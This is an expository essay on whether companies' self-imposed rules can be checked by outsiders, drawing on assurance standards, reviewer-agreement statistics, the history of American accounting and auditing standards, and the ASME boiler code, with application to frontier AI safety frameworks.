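# Written Compliance Standards and Whether Self-Regulation Can Be Checked: Accounting, Engineering, Nuclear Power and AI Safety Frameworks

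## What makes a company's promise checkable by an outsider?

Self-regulation means that companies write rules for their own conduct and promise to follow them, when no law sets what the rules must contain. It can move faster than legislation and use knowledge that only the industry has. Its weakness is that whoever writes the rules also decides whether anyone has broken them, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes as companies "checking their own homework". The usual remedy is an outside auditor. Auditors of company accounts, inspectors of boilers and regulators of nuclear plants check against written standards that took many years to develop. Developers of the most capable AI systems now publish safety rules too, but there are no standards of comparable age or detail for checking them.

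The AI industry's main form of self-regulation is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that published one after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In these frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become due, and commits to testing whether a model has reached it. For example, if tests show that a model could take a novice most of the way to making a nerve agent, the developer might have to tighten security or delay the release. A Californian law and a European code of practice now refer to these documents,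 but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as voluntary risk management and notes that there are few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised external audits.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that almost nobody except the people who carry out a framework knows whether the company follows it. The public and the government don't know, and the company's own directors and senior managers may not either, so they too can count as outsiders.

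### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call an independent check of this kind an assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international rules for these checks, and ISAE 3000 is its general standard for checking anything other than past financial figures. The current version, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), has applied to reports since December 2015. The latest amendments (IAASB, 2026) cover only the use of outside experts and take effect on 15 December 2026.

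An assurance engagement needs three parties. The responsible party is the one whose conduct is checked, the practitioner checks it, and the users rely on the result. The engagement also needs a subject matter, criteria, evidence, and a written report with a conclusion. In a review of an AI developer, the subject matter might be everything the company did last year to test and secure its models. The criteria would be the commitments in its framework. The evidence would come from test logs, minutes, access records and interviews, and the conclusion would state how well the company's conduct met its commitments. The responsible party can be one of the users but never the only one. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, adds that a company's managers can be the responsible party and its board the users, so a review that only the board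 will read can still qualify.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the reviewer measures what the company did. ISAE 3000 governs how a reviewer accepts the work, gathers evidence and reports, but it supplies no criteria. A reviewer who followed it fully while examining an AI developer would still need another source for what the developer ought to have done. The IAASB does set out five characteristics that suitable criteria must have. The table pairs each one with an invented example of a rule about model testing that lacks it.

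| Characteristic | What it requires | A testing rule that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users make decisions | Counts hours of testing, when users want to know what the model can do |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing that could reasonably change those decisions | Covers the model alone, though customers will use it with web access and software tools |
| Reliability | Different reviewers get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Asks for "appropriate" tests |
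| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Lets the company pick the tests after seeing the scores |
| Understandability | Users can follow the result | Reports a grade on an internal scale that nobody outside can interpret |

Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria for a review. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client will not change them, the reviewer must turn down the engagement unless a law requires them to accept it. A reviewer who discovers the problem during the engagement must consider withdrawing. If they stay, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

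A company may nevertheless write its own criteria. The IAASB accepts criteria designed for a single engagement, provided the outcome does not mislead users. Criteria that come from a law, or from a recognised body of experts with a transparent procedure, are presumed suitable as long as they are relevant to what users need to know. A company's own criteria are not, so the reviewer has to examine them first. Where suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject matter, the reviewer can report on that part alone, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. For example, a developer might get a sound opinion on who had access to its model files but none on whether its risk assessments were any good.

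### Two levels of confidence

Reviewers offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they state the result positively, writing that "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with the relevant rule. A failing is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. The reviewer refers to the procedures performed and reports that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company fell materially short.

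A hurried reader may think those two sentences mean the same thing. The second means only that a less thorough review found no problems. How thorough that review is can vary widely, because the IAASB allows any level of confidence from "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. Choosing limited assurance cannot make up for a promise that nobody can measure. If reviewers cannot evaluate a subject matter consistently, it is unfit for both reasonable and limited assurance.

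### Keeping a rule and having a good rule

Suppose a developer promises, "We will test models thoroughly before release." It runs automated tests on a model for four days. It then trains the model for two more weeks, gives 500 business customers access, and opens it to the public a month later.

One reviewer considers four days a lot of testing, counts the public launch as the release, and concludes that the company kept its promise. Another concludes that the company broke it, because customers got access before the launch and the version they received was not the one tested. Both readings are defensible, since the promise doesn't define how much testing is enough, which version must be tested, or what counts as the release. The reviewers disagree about adherence, meaning whether a company did what its rules say.

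A separate question is whether the rules are adequate, meaning good enough for their purpose if the company followed them. Nobody can answer that for this promise either, because it specifies neither the harm that the testing should prevent nor what the company would have to do to follow it.

Suppose a developer makes a narrower promise. Before any customer gets access, staff must run a named 300-question test on that exact version of the model, and if it answers more than 60 questions correctly, the safety committee must consent in writing before release. A reviewer can check adherence with a version number, a score sheet and a dated signature. The rule is also specific enough for people to argue about its adequacy. The questions may be the wrong ones, 60 may be far too high, or the committee may never have refused consent. The company could follow the rule exactly and still release a dangerous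 model. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews, which check adherence, from adequacy reviews, which assess the framework itself and how the company implements it.

A vague commitment can leave a reviewer unable to reach a verdict, which might be the safer outcome. Homewood and colleagues warn that a commitment can also be so loose that a wide range of conduct satisfies it, so the review becomes box-ticking and the company gets a pass that means very little.

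### Measuring agreement

The example of the two reviewers above suggests that a promise is checkable to the extent that two competent reviewers, working separately from the same evidence, reach the same finding. This working definition turns the IAASB's reliability characteristic into a test that one can run.

Counting how often the reviewers agree is a start, but it flatters them, since two people who ticked boxes at random would agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets it out, the formula is

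κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Take a framework with 50 clauses, where two reviewers mark each clause "met" or "not met".

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
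| A: met | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| A: not met | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 50 |

The two reviewers agree on 28 + 10 = 38 of the 50 clauses, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 38/50, or 0.76. Each reviewer answered "met" 34 times in 50, or 0.68 of the time, and "not met" 0.32 of the time. They would both choose "met" by chance on 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46 of the clauses and both choose "not met" on 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is about 0.56. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.45, which is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

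A widely used scale rates scores from 0.41 to 0.60, and so 0.45, as "moderate", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read scans, describes the bands as arbitrary. What each reviewer would publish may be more informative. Both would report 34 clauses met and 16 not met, so the two reports would look identical to an outsider. Yet six of the failures on each list are missing from the other, and the reviewers agree on only ten of the 22 clauses that at least one of them failed.

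Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most verdicts are the same, which matters here because most companies presumably keep most of their rules. If the same reviewers agree on "met" for 38 clauses, never agree on "not met", and split the other twelve six and six as before, raw agreement is still 0.76, but chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa drops below zero. Something similar happened in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)*, where pairs of annotators judged whether 568 criticisms that human referees had made of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of them, but kappa was 0.12, which implies chance agreement of about 83%. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 on the same judgments. Readers therefore can't tell much from a single agreement figure without the table of counts behind it.

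Expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback (2026)*, three experts rated the safety of AI responses in mental health. Their agreement was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was −0.20. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. The disagreement came from different clinical approaches, which each rater applied consistently, rather than from carelessness.

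How consistently outsiders can check a promise also depends on how the question is worded. Zhu compared successive versions of the AI frameworks and coded whether each change was material and whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed it. Two AI models then recoded a sample of fifty commitments using the same written instructions. On materiality they matched Zhu's codes almost perfectly, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. On disclosure, where the options were "announced", "partially announced" and "silent", alpha fell to about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced". Merging those two raised raw agreement from 0.76 to 0.94, but the merged category no longer distinguishes full disclosure from partial. No human coded the material independently of Zhu,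 so these figures are a poor guide to how well two human auditors would agree.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since two people with the same training can miss the same problem. And if a rule requires only that a document exist, reviewers will agree almost perfectly about something of little importance. A finding about whether a company kept its promise can be trusted only if the promise is checkable in this sense, but a checkable promise may still be inadequate.

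### The claim in two forms

People who doubt that outsiders can audit AI developers often point to the lack of codified standards, meaning written criteria that a recognised body maintains and that apply to many companies. The strong form of this argument, that there is no real verification without codified standards, has to rest on the practical claim that companies left to themselves do not write criteria on which independent reviewers would agree. It cannot be true by definition, because some verification doesn't need such standards. Brundage and colleagues come near the strong form when they write that auditing requires "a meaningful set of safety and security standards", but they define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. A reviewer can often do that without an industry standard. ISAE 3000 also allows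 criteria written by the company itself.

The weak form of the claim is that standards make verification more consistent and cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar point about consistency. It says the lack of technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities can lead assessors to design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Verification would be cheaper partly because the standard's criteria are presumed suitable, so the reviewer wouldn't have to vet them before starting on the evidence.

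A single well-documented audit that worked before any standard existed would refute the strong form of the claim, but not the weak form. Testing the weak form requires comparing how closely reviewers agree, and how much they charge, with and without a standard.

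## How did American accountants and auditors get written standards?

American financial reporting rests on two sets of written rules. Companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Auditors use GAAP as the criteria for testing those accounts, and they carry out the work under generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS), which, like ISAE 3000, supply no criteria of their own. Different committees wrote the two sets, at different speeds and against different kinds of resistance.

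### Auditing before 1933

Before 1933, most audits of American companies were voluntary. *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession* (Sriram and Vollmers, 1997) describes auditors as having little power over their clients. Managers could choose among several ways of valuing assets, and switch between them, without telling readers of the accounts. Much audit work before 1920 was for bankers, who wanted to know whether a borrower's assets would cover a loan. New York passed the first licensing law in 1896, but some states that followed required almost nothing of applicants. George O. May of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse explained in 1915 that if auditors were too strict, directors could publish unaudited accounts or find "some more amenable auditors".

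The first national guidance on audits was a response to a threat of regulation. Edward Hurley, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wanted uniform accounting and federal vetting of auditors. The American Institute of Accountants, founded in 1916 as the profession's national body, helped to prevent this by giving the Federal Reserve Board a guide adapted from an internal Price Waterhouse memorandum. The Board published it in 1917 as *Uniform Accounting*, although it dealt with audit procedure, and reissued it in 1918 under a more modest title. Under the guide, auditors could rely on what the client told them about inventories, and were to ask customers to confirm receivables, the money they owed the client, "if time permits and clients do not object".

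Historians disagree about whether the guide did any good. Wootton and Wolk think it led many firms to adopt minimum standards sooner. Sriram and Vollmers argue that it lowered standards, because managers could now cite an official document when they refused checks that many people considered vital.

### The Securities Acts

After the crash of 1929, Congress removed one of the options that May had described, which was to go without an auditor. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that offered securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require the same of companies already listed on an exchange. Directors could still look for a more amenable auditor.

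Neither Act set out accounting principles. The SEC had the power to write them, and in 1937 its chief accountant, Carman Blough, told the profession to develop uniform practice or the Commission would do it. In *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*, Zeff (2001) traces the profession's own rule-making to this warning.

In April 1938 the SEC adopted a policy, included in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), that relied on accounting rules written by others. If a company's accounts followed a principle without "substantial authoritative support" on a material point, the SEC would presume that they were misleading, even if a footnote explained what the company had done. If the company's method had such support but the SEC preferred a different one, a footnote was enough, unless the SEC had already published its view.

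This let the SEC reject the worst accounts. In May 1938 it published the case of a new industrial company with no record of earnings. The company had paid $200,000 for its plant but carried it at about $720,000, based on an appraisal. The SEC made the company value the plant at cost. However, the policy gave no way to choose between two methods that both had respectable backing, so two similar companies could still report different profits from the same events.

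### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

Auditing changed because of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange and whose auditor was Price Waterhouse. McKesson's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked at the company under false names, one as assistant treasurer and one as head of shipping and warehousing. A third brother ran dummy firms outside the company.

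The company reported assets of $87 million for 1937, of which about $19 million did not exist. The conspirators had invented $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables and $75,000 in the bank. They had also recorded $18 million of imaginary sales and a gross profit of $1.8 million on them.

All of this was part of a fictitious trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses. An agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold them to customers abroad and had the suppliers ship them directly. Manning & Company, a Montreal banking firm, collected from the customers and paid the suppliers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either imaginary or fronts. The foreign customers were real firms, but they had done no such business with McKesson. In earlier years, real money had left McKesson for these deals, $24.8 million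 in total, and all but $2.9 million of it came back disguised as customers' payments or bank transfers.

The fraud came to light in December 1938. The following March, the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent members a confidential letter summarising the auditors' testimony about their work. The table combines that summary with the omissions the SEC later identified.

| Item | What the auditors checked | What they left out |
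|---|---|---|
| Inventory, until about 1935 | Signed stock sheets, stock records, and prices in invoices and trade journals | Looking for the drugs at the Bridgeport plant, where the company claimed to keep them |
| Inventory, from about 1935 | Letters from the five suppliers confirming the quantities they held | Finding out independently whether the suppliers were genuine |
| Receivables | Invoices, shipping notices, and later payments in Manning's statements | Writing to the customers |
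| Agent and bank | The agency contract, a guarantee, a credit report and the bank's confirmation of its balance | Independent inquiries about either firm |

The auditors checked documents against other documents, and the conspirators had forged both. Even the suppliers' letters, mailed to the auditors' own offices, were forged. Letters asking the foreign customers to confirm their debts would have reached people who knew nothing about them. Coster asked the auditors not to send any, and they agreed, partly because the accounts looked excellent, with large payments after the year-end and no bad debts. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reports that a Price Waterhouse man reacted to the news by exclaiming that the crude drug department was "the best-run department in the business".

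The audit for 1937 took 21,000 hours. The auditors spent about 97% of that time on honest units, mostly wholesale houses, which held some 70% of the reported assets. That left roughly 630 hours for the units that held the other 30%, including all the fictitious assets.

The SEC heard 46 witnesses, including 12 accountants from other firms who testified as experts, and reported in December 1940. It found that Price Waterhouse had largely followed the procedures the profession then considered mandatory, and that those procedures were inadequate. It also faulted how the auditors did the work, because over 14 years they had come across many oddities that an inquisitive auditor would have followed up. The SEC doubted that even accountants who believed in checking only the records would have excused the failure to question the employees who took the inventory. Better rules alone might therefore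 not have prevented this audit's failure.

Price Waterhouse argued that a reasonably priced audit couldn't be expected to catch a conspiracy led by the company's president. The SEC replied that finding gross overstatements was a major purpose of an audit, whoever had caused them. It agreed that auditors didn't need to check every transaction, since here that would only have meant reading more forged documents. The auditors had needed evidence from outside the company's records. Many accountants already inspected stock and wrote to customers, which was considered good practice but optional, so the profession only had to make these checks normal.

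### Into the warehouse

The Institute acted before the SEC issued its report. Its council approved new procedures in May 1939, five months after the fraud came to light, and its members approved a revised version in September. That version, *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, is the first statement in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). If inventories are material, auditors must attend the count and satisfy themselves that the company's methods work. They may also ask staff to recount items while they watch. If receivables are a significant share of assets, auditors must confirm them directly with the debtors. Both duties apply "wherever practicable and reasonable". If an outside warehouse holds the goods, auditors may accept its written confirmation but must inquire further when the amounts are significant, a rule that would have covered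 McKesson's five suppliers.

A department store that the Institute used as a test case in February 1940 illustrates how auditing changed. Before 1939 an auditor could do most of the work in the office, using the ledgers, stock sheets and invoices. Now someone from the audit firm had to watch the staff count the stock and perhaps choose shelves for a recount. The auditor did not value the goods, because the Institute insisted that accountants were not appraisers. Time reported that the directors of Schenley, a distiller, went further and hired consulting engineers to prove that the company's $44 million of stock existed.

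Confirming receivables was harder, since a store might have tens of thousands of small household accounts. The Institute allowed the "negative" form of confirmation, a letter that gives the balance and asks for a reply only if it is wrong. Auditors could write to a sample of customers, and the better the store's controls, the smaller the sample could be. This was cheap, but silence is weaker evidence than a signed reply, because the auditor can't tell a customer who agrees with the balance from one who threw the letter away.

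The phrase "practicable and reasonable" also let auditors omit a check without telling the reader, provided they judged that it failed that test and satisfied themselves by other means. The Institute narrowed this exemption considerably in its 1940 statement by adding that it expected very few such cases in commerce and industry. An auditor who omitted a check that was practicable and reasonable had to include a clear exception in the report.

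All this was harder because most companies closed their books on 31 December. Their inventory counts therefore fell due together, in a season when audit firms already depended on temporary staff. The Institute and the SEC urged companies to end their financial year when inventory was low, and many did, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Accounting Profession*.

In its 1940 report, the SEC considered prescribing audit steps itself but decided to leave them to the profession until it had reason, from experience, to do otherwise.

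### The ten auditing standards

From March 1941 the SEC required auditors to state in each report whether the audit had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". They also had to name any normal procedure they had omitted for a significant item and explain why. The *Memorandum for American Institute of Accountants* (1941), a legal analysis of the draft rule, records that the SEC wanted an objective test in place of a subjective one. It warns that auditors would be stating a fact where they had previously given an opinion. That would increase their civil and criminal liability, and they would come under pressure to follow standard procedures even against their own judgment.

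Nobody had yet written the standards down, and the SEC's draft had referred to "generally accepted auditing standards, if any". The SEC explained that it meant the normal procedures that properly trained people applied with professional competence. For seven years, auditors declared that they had met standards that had no official text. The Institute's committee on auditing procedure published a summary of the standards in October 1947. Members adopted its nine standards in September 1948, and a tenth grew out of a further statement that they adopted in 1949.

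| Group | What the standards require |
|---|---|
| General | 1. Adequate training and proficiency<br>2. An independent attitude of mind<br>3. Due professional care |
| Field work | 4. Adequate planning and supervision of assistants<br>5. A proper study of the company's internal controls, to decide how much testing to do<br>6. Sufficient competent evidence from inspection, observation, inquiries and confirmations |
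| Reporting | 7. A statement of whether the accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles<br>8. A statement of whether the company applied them consistently with the year before<br>9. Adequate disclosure in the accounts, unless the report states otherwise<br>10. An opinion on the accounts as a whole, or the reasons for not giving one |

Reviewers could easily disagree about words such as "adequate", "due", "proper" and "sufficient". The committee had deliberately kept the standards general. It distinguished procedures, which are acts such as attending a stock count, from standards, which concern the quality of those acts and their objectives. It thought companies varied too much for one programme of procedures to suit them all. The numbered statements contained the detail, such as what an auditor should do about inventories at a department store.

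In October 1948 the Institute also issued a new model report, with one paragraph for each set of rules. In the first, the auditor states that the examination followed generally accepted auditing standards. In the second, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, in conformity with generally accepted accounting principles. Either paragraph could be wrong while the other was right, because a careful audit could miss a false figure and a careless one could approve accounts that happened to be correct.

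The SEC has since dropped part of its objective test, so auditors no longer have to list omitted procedures just because the profession regards them as normal. The current rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires auditors to state which professional standards they applied and name any omitted procedures they themselves thought necessary.

### Licences and penalties

General wording is easier to apply consistently when the people applying it have similar training. In 1917 only three state boards accepted the Institute's offer of a uniform examination for certified public accountants. Most states used it by 1937, and all of them by 1952. The examination set a common minimum of knowledge, and accountants could lose their licences.

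The Institute could discipline its members, but it had only about 2,000 in the mid-1930s, when the country had around 15,000 certified public accountants. The SEC had power over anyone who signed a report for a company that filed accounts with it, and it could refuse to treat an auditor as independent. In a 1937 release it described doing so to a firm because one partner's shares in the client were worth more than 1% of that partner's personal fortune. In 1941 its chief accountant said that auditors were not independent if a client had agreed to cover losses from the auditors' own negligence, because the agreement removed much of their incentive to be careful.

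The SEC could also bar accountants from practising before it. It disqualified some permanently, and in 1957 it suspended the large firm Touche, Niven, Bailey & Smart. These sanctions gave auditors a reason to follow the Institute's statements even though the Institute was a voluntary body.

### Three attempts at accounting principles

Accounting principles were harder to settle than audit procedures because the choice of method changes a company's reported profit. The Institute's Committee on Accounting Procedure began issuing bulletins in 1939 and had issued 48 by 1957. Its 21 part-time members came from accounting firms and universities, with none from industry. The bulletins did not bind the Institute's members, but anyone who departed from one had to justify it, and the SEC's staff tended to enforce them.

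Zeff identifies three disagreements that kept the committee from eliminating alternative methods. Arthur Andersen & Co. wanted all companies to use uniform methods, but Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells thought managers should choose the methods that suited their circumstances. The firms also disagreed about whether the committee should force practice to change or only catalogue what was already accepted. Finally, some wanted to adjust the accounts for rising prices, while others, firmly backed by the SEC, defended historical cost, the price the company originally paid. Members were reluctant to outlaw any method that had become common. The 1938 policy made them more reluctant, since wide use of a method was itself a reason to think it had authoritative support.

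Leonard Spacek, the managing partner of Arthur Andersen, publicly accused the committee of giving in to industry. The Institute investigated and rejected the charge, and its leaders then tried and failed to expel him. In December 1957 the Institute put him on the special committee set up to find a better approach.

The result was the Accounting Principles Board, which took over in 1959. Research was meant to help members agree on fundamentals first, from which they could then derive answers to particular questions. In 1962 the Board rejected its researchers' study of broad principles as too far from current practice. The SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board* notes that after three years the Board had no results and went back to addressing issues one at a time, as the old committee had done. The Board's members were still mostly practising accountants with other jobs, including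 one from each of the eight largest firms, and an opinion needed a two-thirds majority.

One of the first specific issues the Accounting Principles Board took up was the investment tax credit. In 1962 Congress allowed companies that bought new equipment to deduct up to 7% of the cost from their tax bill. Suppose a company receives a $70,000 credit on a $1 million machine that it expects to use for ten years. The flow-through method adds the whole $70,000 to the first year's profit, while the deferral method adds $7,000 a year for ten years. The company has the same cash either way, but its first-year profit differs by $63,000.

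The Board chose deferral in December 1962. Several of the largest firms objected and declined to require their clients to use it, and in January 1963 the SEC announced that it would accept more than one method. In 1964 the Board gave way and allowed both methods, though it still called deferral preferable. When the Board tried again to require deferral in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose.

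The old committee had usually failed because its members could not agree. The Board did reach the required majority on the tax credit, but it failed because neither the big firms nor the SEC would support its rule. Although the written rule was clear, the people who had to apply it could refuse without penalty.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the Board in 1973, and its design dealt with both problems. A separate foundation appointed and paid its seven full-time members, so they no longer answered to clients or firms. In December 1973 the SEC formally recognised the FASB's standards as having substantial authoritative support. The Institute also changed its ethics code that year. Members could no longer certify that accounts followed GAAP if the accounts departed materially from an FASB standard, except in unusual cases where following the standard would have made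 them misleading.

Companies that disliked a standard then tried other ways to oppose it. In 1996, after a dispute over stock options, an organization of financial executives proposed changes to the foundation that the SEC saw as an attempt to take control. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, threatened to withdraw recognition unless most trustees represented the public interest, and the foundation agreed, as the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* recounts. Zeff (2021) finds in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* that since the 1990s companies and banks have increasingly asked members of Congress to make the FASB back down.

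### After 2002

In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act mostly kept the existing arrangement for setting accounting principles. It let the SEC continue to recognise a private standard-setter, and in 2003 the SEC reaffirmed the FASB in that role. The act also replaced the voluntary contributions the FASB had depended on, many of them from accounting firms, with compulsory fees from companies that issue securities.

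Auditing changed more, because the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and ended the profession's control over auditing standards for public companies. Only two of the PCAOB's five members may be certified public accountants. The board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can discipline them, so one body now writes the standards and checks whether auditors follow them. In 2003 it adopted the profession's existing standards as interim rules, and it has been replacing or amending them since. The SEC must approve its changes. For example, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Conforming Amendments* (2004) proposed revising the interim standards to fit a new standard on auditing internal controls. The Institute, by then the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, continued to set standards for audits of private companies.

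GAAP was still scattered across several decades of documents. Some of the old committee's bulletins remained in force alongside the Accounting Principles Board's opinions, the FASB's own statements and guidance from other bodies, and accountants needed a ranking to decide which prevailed. In July 2009 the FASB replaced these documents with a single Accounting Standards Codification, which arranges the rules in about 90 topics. Apart from the SEC's own rules, it is the only authoritative source of GAAP for companies. The FASB did not set out to change the substance of the rules, so the Codification still allows both methods for the investment tax credit, with deferral preferred.

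## How did engineers turn boiler safety into rules an inspector could apply?

In 1915, two years before American auditors had any national guidance, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for steam boilers. It specified what an inspector should measure and how to use those measurements to calculate the highest pressure at which a boiler could safely run. The code followed decades of explosions, including one that a careful inspection had failed to prevent.

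### Explosions in the 1880s

A steam boiler is a closed metal shell in which a fire turns water into steam. If the shell tears, the steam and hot water can burst out with enough force to wreck a building. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Forty-seven of the explosions happened at sawmills and other woodworking plants.

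*Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, reports 198 boiler explosions in 1887 and a similar annual average over ten years, and notes that many more probably went unrecorded. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* estimates that the United States had some 100,000 boilers by 1890. On these figures, about one boiler in 500 exploded each year at the end of the decade. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, with a typical rating rising from 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

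The federal government inspected boilers on ships, but in 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* described supervision on land as almost worthless and called for compulsory inspection. Insurers carried out some inspections on land. One of them, Hartford, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and developed construction standards in 1888. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that the manufacturers' association adopted these standards a year later. However, no state had a legal boiler code, so a manufacturer could ignore them.

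### The Grover shoe factory

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It brought down part of the building, and fire trapped workers in the ruins. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117, according to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905).

The boiler dated from 1891, and insurers had inspected it throughout its life. An inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it safe. The factory apparently didn't use it again until the day before the explosion. The evidence was against the usual explanation, that an engineer had let the water run low. Massachusetts law required every boiler to have a plug that would melt if the water fell too far, and the plug in the wreckage was intact.

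The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where two overlapping plates are riveted together. Such cracks start on the hidden surfaces between the plates. An inspector can't see one, and the boiler doesn't leak, until the crack breaks through the plate or reaches a rivet hole. The Locomotive was Hartford's own journal, and Hartford's inspector had passed the boiler, so the company had a motive to call the crack undetectable. But five experts at the inquest, including two state inspectors, agreed that no known test could find one. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler.

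*The Grover Disaster* (Canavan, 2018) suggests that extra load on the boiler may also have played a part. The company had added a fourth floor to a factory whose boiler served three, and there is no record that its engineers considered the added load. Either way, the inspector had not skipped a known test. The inspection was inadequate, in the sense used earlier, because it could not detect the danger that mattered.

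### From a state board to a national code

Governor W. L. Douglas of Massachusetts was himself a Brockton shoe manufacturer. After the disaster, the state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which issued rules in 1907 and 1908. ASME's *145 Years and Counting* describes the board as a direct result of the explosion.

ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a national code in 1911. Invention & Technology notes that Meier ran a boiler company and that John A. Stevens, who chaired the code committee, had served on the Massachusetts board. The other members included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two more boiler manufacturers. An advisory committee added representatives of railroads, boiler users and makers of particular types of boiler.

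Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted inspection rules different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of "propaganda for state control of boiler design".

The committee compromised to meet many of the practical objections. In its covering letter, reprinted with the code in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), it explained that the rules avoid "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". In September 1914 the committee held a conference with manufacturers on the specification for steel plate. It later accepted further changes from them, and four trade associations then endorsed the result. The code applied only to stationary boilers and had separate, easier rules for those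 already in use. The committee also recommended hearings at least every two years, where anyone affected could ask for changes. These compromises did not address Parker's objection to state control itself.

The committee submitted its final report in February 1915. The published code, called the 1914 edition, was ASME's first and had 114 small pages.

### Calculating a safe pressure

The central rule for an inspector was the formula for the maximum allowable working pressure of a boiler's cylindrical shell:

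P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

TS is the tensile strength of the steel, the pull at which it breaks, in pounds per square inch. The plate's thickness is t and the shell's inside radius is R, both in inches. E is the efficiency of the joint, its strength as a fraction of solid plate's. FS is the factor of safety.

The formula comes from balancing two forces. In a ring of the shell one inch long, steam at pressure P pushes the two halves apart with a force of 2 × R × P. The steel resists on both sides, and if both are as weak as the joint, it can hold at most 2 × TS × t × E. The shell bursts when the steam's force reaches that limit, at a pressure of TS × t × E / R. Dividing this pressure by the factor of safety gives the highest pressure at which the owner may run the boiler.

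For example, a boiler might have a radius of 30 inches, plates half an inch thick made of steel with a strength of 55,000 psi, and a joint with 80% efficiency. Its calculated bursting pressure would be 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 30, or about 733 psi. The code set a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, so the working pressure limit would be about 147 psi.

The code also fixed where each number came from:

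- **Strength:** The steelmaker tested samples from every plate and stamped the minimum strength on it in three places. The boiler maker had to leave at least one stamp visible.
- **Thickness:** The inspector used the thinnest plate in the weakest section of the shell.
- **Joint efficiency:** The builder calculated every way in which the joint could fail, such as the plate tearing between rivet holes or the rivets shearing, and used the lowest result.

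Two inspectors who took the same measurements would therefore get the same pressure limit. The finished boiler also had to withstand water pressure of one and a half times that limit, or 220 psi in this example.

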